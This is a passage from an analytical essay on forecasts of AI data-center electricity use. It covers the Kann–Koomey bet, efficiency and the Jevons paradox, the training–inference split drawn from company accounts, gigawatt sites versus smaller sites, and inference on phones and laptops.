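| Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory | US | 176 TWh in 2023 | 649 TWh, or 11.8% (range 9.5–15.3%) |
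| EPRI | US | 4–5% in 2024 | 9–17% |

Kann will probably win his bet. Lawrence Berkeley's lowest figure for 2030, 521 terawatt-hours, is an average load of 59 gigawatts, and capacity has to be higher than average load. The bet would be closer under EPRI's lowest scenario, in which data centers use 9% of American electricity in 2030. If total electricity use grows 2% a year, that would be about 2.3 times what data centers used in 2024, but less than twice what they probably used in 2025. The result would then depend on the baseline, which Kann and Koomey had trouble agreeing on.

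Koomey's single doubling is near the bottom of both American ranges. In EPRI's low scenario, companies finish most of the projects now under construction and a quarter of those in advanced planning by 2030, according to its *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* (2026). To reach 13%, they would have to finish everything under construction, three-quarters of the advanced projects and a tenth of those in early planning. Koomey could still be right if many planned projects fail. His figure is almost identical to the IEA's central projection for the world.

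There are reasons to discount the higher forecasts. Koomey complained that forecasters often took Nvidia's sales plans and treated them as electricity demand. Lawrence Berkeley's model is more detailed, but it also starts from planned equipment shipments. Its results depend heavily on how hard the equipment is assumed to run. Assuming busier AI servers that draw more power when idle raises the 2030 figure to 782 terawatt-hours, while assuming more AI chips raises it only to 664. In Texas, requests to connect large loads grew from about 42 gigawatts to 226 in under two years, and Kann told Bullard that most of that clearly wouldn't get built. PJM, the country's largest grid operator, lowered its demand outlook in January 2026, according to the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *Planning the Grid in an Age of Uncertain Demand Growth*.

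No one can yet test Koomey's prediction that growth will level off after the doubling. Some forecasters expect growth to continue. The IEA says demand could be higher after 2030 as shortages ease, and BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026), from November, forecasts that data-center demand will quadruple by 2035. Koomey distrusts long-range forecasts like these.

Kann's forecast of scarcity in 2030 looks reasonable so far. The IEA found that shortages had worsened over the previous year and expected memory for AI chips to remain scarce until at least the end of 2027. According to Bullard's slides, manufacturers had orders for more than 100 gigawatts of gas turbines in 2028 and the capacity to make about 60 gigawatts a year. But a shortage in 2028 doesn't guarantee one in 2030, especially if investors pull back.

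### Revenue and the autumn 2026 sell-off

Koomey's doubt about demand has fared worst, because AI's errors haven't kept customers away. According to the IEA, major AI providers reported that their active users tripled and their revenue grew fivefold in a year. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) put the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July.

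It is less clear whether the revenue will pay for the data centers. *Why AI demand for energy will continue to increase* (MacCarthy and Klaus, August 2025) cited an estimate that the industry needed $600 billion a year in revenue to justify its spending on Nvidia's chips. Spending has grown since then. The largest technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025, and the IEA expected that to rise 75% in 2026, to about $700 billion. Revenue doesn't have to match this spending immediately, because not all of it is for AI and data centers last for years. But the companies can no longer fund the construction from their own cash, and the IEA warns that load growth now depends partly on investor sentiment.

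That sentiment weakened in the autumn. On 5 November 2026 the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5%, to about 12% below its October record, The Next Web reported. Reuters attributed the fall partly to worries about financing and the returns on AI spending. As in January 2025, share prices are weak evidence of how much electricity AI will use. A long decline could reduce load by making construction harder to finance, though probably with a delay. Bullard reminded Kann that broadband companies kept building after the Nasdaq bubble burst in March 2000 because they had already committed the money.

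### Kann's view in 2026

Kann became more cautious about the long run. In the February crossover with the podcast Volts, host David Roberts asked him whether demand would come close to the higher projections. "I don't think I am smart enough to know the answer to that question," Kann said (transcript in Roberts, 2026, *Volts/Catalyst pod crossover*). He expected the grid to be "bursting at the seams" for a period, but he didn't know how long. Roberts argued that forecasts of more data centers than anyone could power were good evidence that those data centers wouldn't be built.

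In April Kann told Varun Sivaram of Emerald AI that construction had kept accelerating and had perhaps "gone parabolic". Emerald AI helps data centers draw less power when the grid is strained, and Kann's firm had just led a $25 million investment in it. Sivaram predicted that the cost of running AI would fall toward the cost of the power it uses. Kann agreed that inference would probably keep getting cheaper until the market was "saturated with it", perhaps in five or ten years, or even two, according to Latitude Media's transcript.

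Six months earlier, Kann had said he didn't know where the limit to the Jevons paradox was. A saturated market is one limit, because once people have all the AI they want, further efficiency gains reduce load. Kann didn't draw that conclusion on air, but his long-run view had moved close to Koomey's.

### Why rising load doesn't prove the Jevons paradox

Google's figures show that efficiency and electricity use can rise together. In an August 2025 paper, *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, the company reported that the median text prompt in its Gemini apps used 0.24 watt-hours, 33 times less than a year earlier. According to Google's environmental report, its data centers used about 31 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, 27% more than in 2023.

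The two figures measure different things. Using 31 terawatt-hours in a year would take about 350 billion median prompts a day, so most of that electricity must have gone to other work, such as search, video, cloud customers and training. The median also barely reflects heavy use. The IEA says generating video or running AI agents can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text query. If one prompt in a hundred used 1,000 times as much energy as each of the others, the average would be about 11 times the median.

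The industry-wide figures are similar. The IEA estimates that energy per AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year, while electricity use at AI-focused data centers rose 50% in 2025. If all of that electricity had gone to identical tasks, their number would have risen 15-fold. To know whether efficiency caused the increase in load, one has to know what would have happened without it. At least three explanations fit the same data, as these invented figures for load without the efficiency gain illustrate:

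| Explanation | Load without the efficiency gain | Actual load | Effect of efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better models attracted more use | 6 times as high | 1.5 times as high | Cut load by three-quarters |
| Lower prices attracted more use (Jevons) | 1.2 times as high | 1.5 times as high | Raised load by a quarter |
| Power was scarce, so companies used all they could get | 1.5 times as high | 1.5 times as high | None |

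Koomey and Masanet favor the first explanation. They write that demand is outpacing efficiency because "a new technology is expanding quickly", not because AI has become more efficient. That's plausible, but they don't test it, and they also say that researchers often use efficiency gains to train bigger models, which increases electricity use. Kann doesn't test his verdict that DeepSeek was a Jevons case either.

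A better test would look at price changes that came without a change in the model, such as DeepSeek's price rise for V3 in February 2025. Researchers could compare the change in use of V3 with the change in use of rival models whose prices stayed the same. However, some customers would have switched to a rival, so the result would overstate how much total AI use responds to price. A price change across the whole market would be more informative, if researchers could separate its effect from that of better models arriving.

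Researchers could test the supply-limit explanation by comparing data centers that adopted the same efficiency improvement at the same time, some with spare grid capacity and some without. If limited supply determines how much power data centers use, the constrained sites should keep drawing as much as before, while power use at the others could fall. AI companies have the usage and power records needed for this, but they publish few of them, and the IEA is still asking for more systematic disclosure.

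## Training, inference and where the electricity is used

The effect of an efficiency gain on load also depends on whether it makes training cheaper, inference cheaper or both. A company trains a model once but pays for inference every time someone uses it, so for a single model:

*total energy = training energy + number of queries × energy per query*

Suppose, purely for illustration, that training takes 50 gigawatt-hours and people then send the model a billion queries a day at 0.3 watt-hours each. Inference uses 0.3 gigawatt-hours a day and overtakes training after about 167 days. If training alone becomes ten times cheaper, inference overtakes it after about 17 days. The first year of use, in gigawatt-hours, looks like this:

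| | Training | Inference | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 50 | 110 | 160 |
| Training ten times cheaper | 5 | 110 | 115 |
| Inference ten times cheaper | 50 | 11 | 61 |

If AI use stayed constant, more efficient training would save 28% of the electricity and more efficient inference would save 62%. But use probably won't stay constant. The rebound in inference depends on customers finding more uses for AI when it gets cheaper. In training, the developer alone can cause the whole rebound by using the savings to train a bigger model, which may then need more energy for every query.

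### Reasoning models and agents

Two changes in how people use AI have increased the electricity used for inference. Reasoning models such as R1 produce much more text per query, which raises the energy each query uses. Software agents increase the number of queries, because an agent may call a model many times to finish one task.

Kimber told Kann in February 2025 that he expected small models on phones to handle simple jobs and send "thousands of queries to bigger, more capable models" for anything harder, according to Latitude Media's transcript. He compared the effect to adding billions of people to the internet. Ben Lee, a computer engineer at the University of Pennsylvania and visiting researcher at Google, made a similar argument to Kann in December 2025. He said that because people can only type so fast, most inference requests will increasingly come from other software.

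A small share of energy-intensive tasks can greatly increase the total energy used for inference. If one in a hundred of the billion daily queries becomes an agent task that uses 100 times as much energy, daily inference energy nearly doubles. Cumulative inference energy then exceeds the energy used for training after 84 days instead of 167.

Recent estimates suggest that demand is growing faster than the industry can serve it. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (June 2026) estimated that the supply of tokens was growing three- to fourfold a year and demand about tenfold, though it warned that the two are hard to compare. Epoch AI expects the shortage to be worst for agents, which have to keep long records of their work in memory. By November, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing capacity as a whole,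 but this was still less than half the estimated tenfold growth in demand. If these figures are roughly right, companies will use up efficiency gains in inference as they arrive, as Kann's supply-limit argument implies.

### Why training needs large sites

Training and inference also need different buildings. In Latitude Media's transcript of the December episode, Lee explains that no single GPU can handle the data needed to train a model with around a trillion parameters, so developers divide the data among up to hundreds of thousands of GPUs. Each GPU trains on its own portion, and at intervals the results are combined and every GPU continues from the combined version. This exchange is slow and expensive, so developers want the chips as close together as possible.

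It also makes the load hard to manage. Power use is high while the chips calculate and drops when they communicate, and these swings can damage data center equipment and cause problems for the grid. Kann said some operators keep the load flat by running dummy calculations, which he found "wild" because the electricity does nothing useful. Lee mentioned batteries as an alternative.

Answering a query requires far less coordination than training. Lee said that one GPU, or perhaps eight in a single machine, can handle it because the model and the user's earlier conversation are both stored there. Some large models need more. DeepSeek's technical report describes spreading V3 across at least 320 chips for the stage that generates answers. But 320 chips at 700 watts each draw less than a quarter of a megawatt, so Lee's conclusion that inference doesn't require a gigawatt site still holds.

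### How companies divide their compute

Kann said in the same episode that AI computation was still mostly training. Lee agreed, then recalled a study he had worked on at Meta in which data preparation, training and inference each used about a third of the energy. That supports Kann only if data preparation counts as part of training. Lee didn't date the study, and Meta has long used AI to rank posts and advertisements, so the split may not apply to chatbots. He thought the shares were changing quickly, with training probably leveling off and inference likely to grow.

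Kimber had gone further in February. He said people had told him two years earlier that only training mattered to a power developer, but he now thought inference would probably use much more electricity than training in the long run.

The best evidence on the split comes from company accounts, which record spending rather than electricity. Epoch AI compiled figures for Anthropic, the maker of Claude, and for the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, adds the first half of 2026:

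| Company and period | R&D compute | Inference compute | Inference share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 40% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | most of $8.9 billion | not given exactly | under a third |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 21% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 5% |

On these figures Kann was right, and Anthropic's split had not moved in Kimber's direction by mid-2026. But the apparent fall in its inference share may not be real, because Epoch AI worked out the 2025 figures from press reports of the company's projections. The split could also have changed already, since Epoch AI puts the company's compute and infrastructure spending for the third quarter of 2026 at almost $10 billion, more than its compute bill for the whole first half.

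But Bullard's DeepSeek comparison counted only the final training run that produced each model, and most R&D compute goes to other work, such as running experiments, generating artificial training data and training models that are never released. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final runs took 9.6% of R&D compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The estimates have wide error margins because they had to guess chip utilization and rental prices. If Anthropic's final runs took the same share as OpenAI's, they cost about $400 million in 2025, a seventh of what the company spent on inference.

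Whether training or inference uses more electricity depends on what counts as training. The worked example included only a final run. If that run is a tenth of the development effort, the whole effort uses 500 gigawatt-hours, and inference would take more than four and a half years to exceed it. Developers usually replace a model long before then. Inference can therefore quickly exceed the energy of any one training run while most of a company's compute still goes to R&D.

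It also limits how much compute a more efficient final training run can save. If two-thirds of a company's compute goes to R&D and a tenth of that goes to final runs, cutting the compute for final runs by 90% reduces the company's total by only 6%.

The accounts probably overstate R&D's share of electricity. Denain and Wu point out that chips used for research spend more time waiting between runs or recovering from failed jobs. A company pays the same rent for an idle chip as for a busy one, but the idle chip draws less power.

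These companies also do not represent the whole industry. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs at Google and Meta together probably used less than half. The rest includes businesses that run finished models and never train large ones, so inference could already use more electricity than training worldwide, but no one has published the figures needed to determine whether it does.

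### One gigawatt site or many smaller ones

In January 2025 Kann asked whether developers would use DeepSeek's efficiency to build models 30 times bigger or more powerful at gigawatt sites, or to get the same performance from a 20-megawatt site. He thought the difference mattered a great deal for power supply. Many data centers built five to ten years earlier were around 20 megawatts, and connections of that size still existed. According to Latitude Media's transcript, one of his firm's portfolio companies had just found an industrial property with 40 megawatts available, but no one could simply find a spare gigawatt anymore. Bullard wondered whether some companies might go back to running AI on their own premises.

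By December the industry had chosen the gigawatt sites. Kann said that effectively all AI computation took place in large central data centers and that developers were building the largest ones they could. That fits the earlier point that a developer can turn any saving in training into a bigger model.

He then asked whether, if the Dallas area needed a gigawatt for inference in five or seven years, it would be easier to find one gigawatt site or ten 100-megawatt sites. Kann thought the single site was probably still easier, but that this could change because few gigawatt sites remained. Lee agreed that smaller sites might eventually be easier to connect. He had studied 15 Meta data centers from before the chatbot boom and found that they ranged from about 15 to 50 megawatts, so the industry knows how to build at that scale. However, older buildings would often need new cooling and power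 equipment because they were designed for ordinary processors, which produce much less heat than GPUs.

Kann suggested that developers weren't building small sites yet because they need the large ones for training anyway, and may as well run inference there until they know which applications will succeed. Lee agreed and added that if training demand flattens, the large sites will have spare chips, and it will be hard to justify building more elsewhere.

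The main reason to build data centers close to users is speed. Sending data across the United States and back takes tens of milliseconds. That delay matters for a self-driving car or a robot, but much less for a chatbot that takes ten seconds to answer. Lee said people were learning to accept waits of that length from generative AI.

When Kann pressed him for a guess about 2035, Lee said that 80% of inference could run locally and 20% in large data centers, which Kann had defined as 100 megawatts or more. Nearly all of the local share would run in smaller "edge" data centers near users, with about 1% on phones and other devices. Training would stay in the large data centers.

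Lee based this on a rule of thumb that a fifth of tasks account for four-fifths of use. Websites already keep their most popular pages on servers near readers. The analogy is only partly convincing, because a server can send the same page to a million people, while a model has to calculate most answers afresh. Lee's own points about patience and spare chips also weaken the case for 80%, as does his expectation that much of the demand will come from software already running in large data centers. The figure is best read as an estimate of how much could move if speed becomes important.

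Even if Lee is right, most of this load would only move. If inference is a third of AI compute, as it roughly was at Anthropic, moving 80% of it would move about 27% of the total. Kann added that total energy use would probably rise because small sites tend to have a worse PUE, and Lee agreed. Lee put Google's PUE at close to 1.1. If the small sites had a PUE of 1.4, moving 80% of inference to them would raise the electricity used for inference by about 22%. A new 100-megawatt site should have a PUE below 1.4, though a converted office basement might have a higher one. The extra energy use could still be worthwhile for a utility if it can connect ten small sites without the new transmission lines that one large site would need.

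### Inference on phones and laptops

Inference on users' own devices would take load away from data centers. In October 2025, two months before the conversation with Lee, Kann named it as one of two shocks that could "blow up the demand story", according to Latitude Media's transcript. The other was a large-scale move to data centers that don't use the grid. In the first scenario, which he described as a possibility rather than a prediction, inference would move to devices and developers would also need fewer and fewer large training sites as models stopped improving.

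If Lee's 1% figure is right, the first part won't happen by 2035. He said a phone might hold a model with seven billion parameters, while a data center can run one with a trillion. A chip powerful enough to run the larger model would drain the phone's battery and make the phone too hot to carry.

*Intelligence Per Watt*, a Stanford study by Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, gives more reason to take the idea seriously. The researchers tested more than 20 models small enough to run on local hardware on a million queries, including real ChatGPT conversations and standard exam questions. The models answered 88.7% of the single-turn queries accurately. For open-ended chat, an answer counted as accurate if an AI judge rated it at least as good as one from a leading model such as GPT-5. Accuracy had improved 3.1-fold since 2023.

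One of the main test machines used an Apple M4 Max laptop chip with 128 gigabytes of memory, which is better hardware than Lee's phone. More importantly, the researchers left out agent tasks and long documents, which use the most energy and where they note that local models trail the best ones by up to 45 percentage points. In the earlier example, where one query in a hundred is an agent task, ordinary queries account for only half of inference energy. Moving 88.7% of them to devices would cut data-center inference by about 44%. If inference is a third of AI compute, the total would fall by about 15%. That would be a serious loss for some developers, but it equals only a few months of growth at recent rates.

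The study also compares efficiency using intelligence per watt, which is average accuracy divided by average power draw. Running the same model, Nvidia's B200, a data-center chip, scored 1.5 times as high as the M4 Max. The measure can't be converted directly into energy per query because it leaves out how long an answer takes. A chip that draws half the power but takes four times as long uses twice the energy. The tests also ran one query at a time, whereas data centers process many together, which reduces the energy used per query. Moving inference to devices would therefore probably raise total electricity use while lowering data-center load.

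The grid could easily supply that extra energy. If a laptop needed three times as much energy per query as a data center, a billion queries a day would draw an average of 37.5 megawatts, spread over millions of homes and offices already connected to the grid.

Devices are improving quickly. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that the best local combination of model and chip delivered 5.3 times as much intelligence per watt in 2025 as in 2023, so Lee's 1% could be much too low for simple queries. But data centers benefit from better small models too, and Kimber's phones would still send them the hard tasks. The demand forecast would be wrong only if devices also took over agent work or developers cut back on R&D, and there is no sign of such cuts in Anthropic's accounts.
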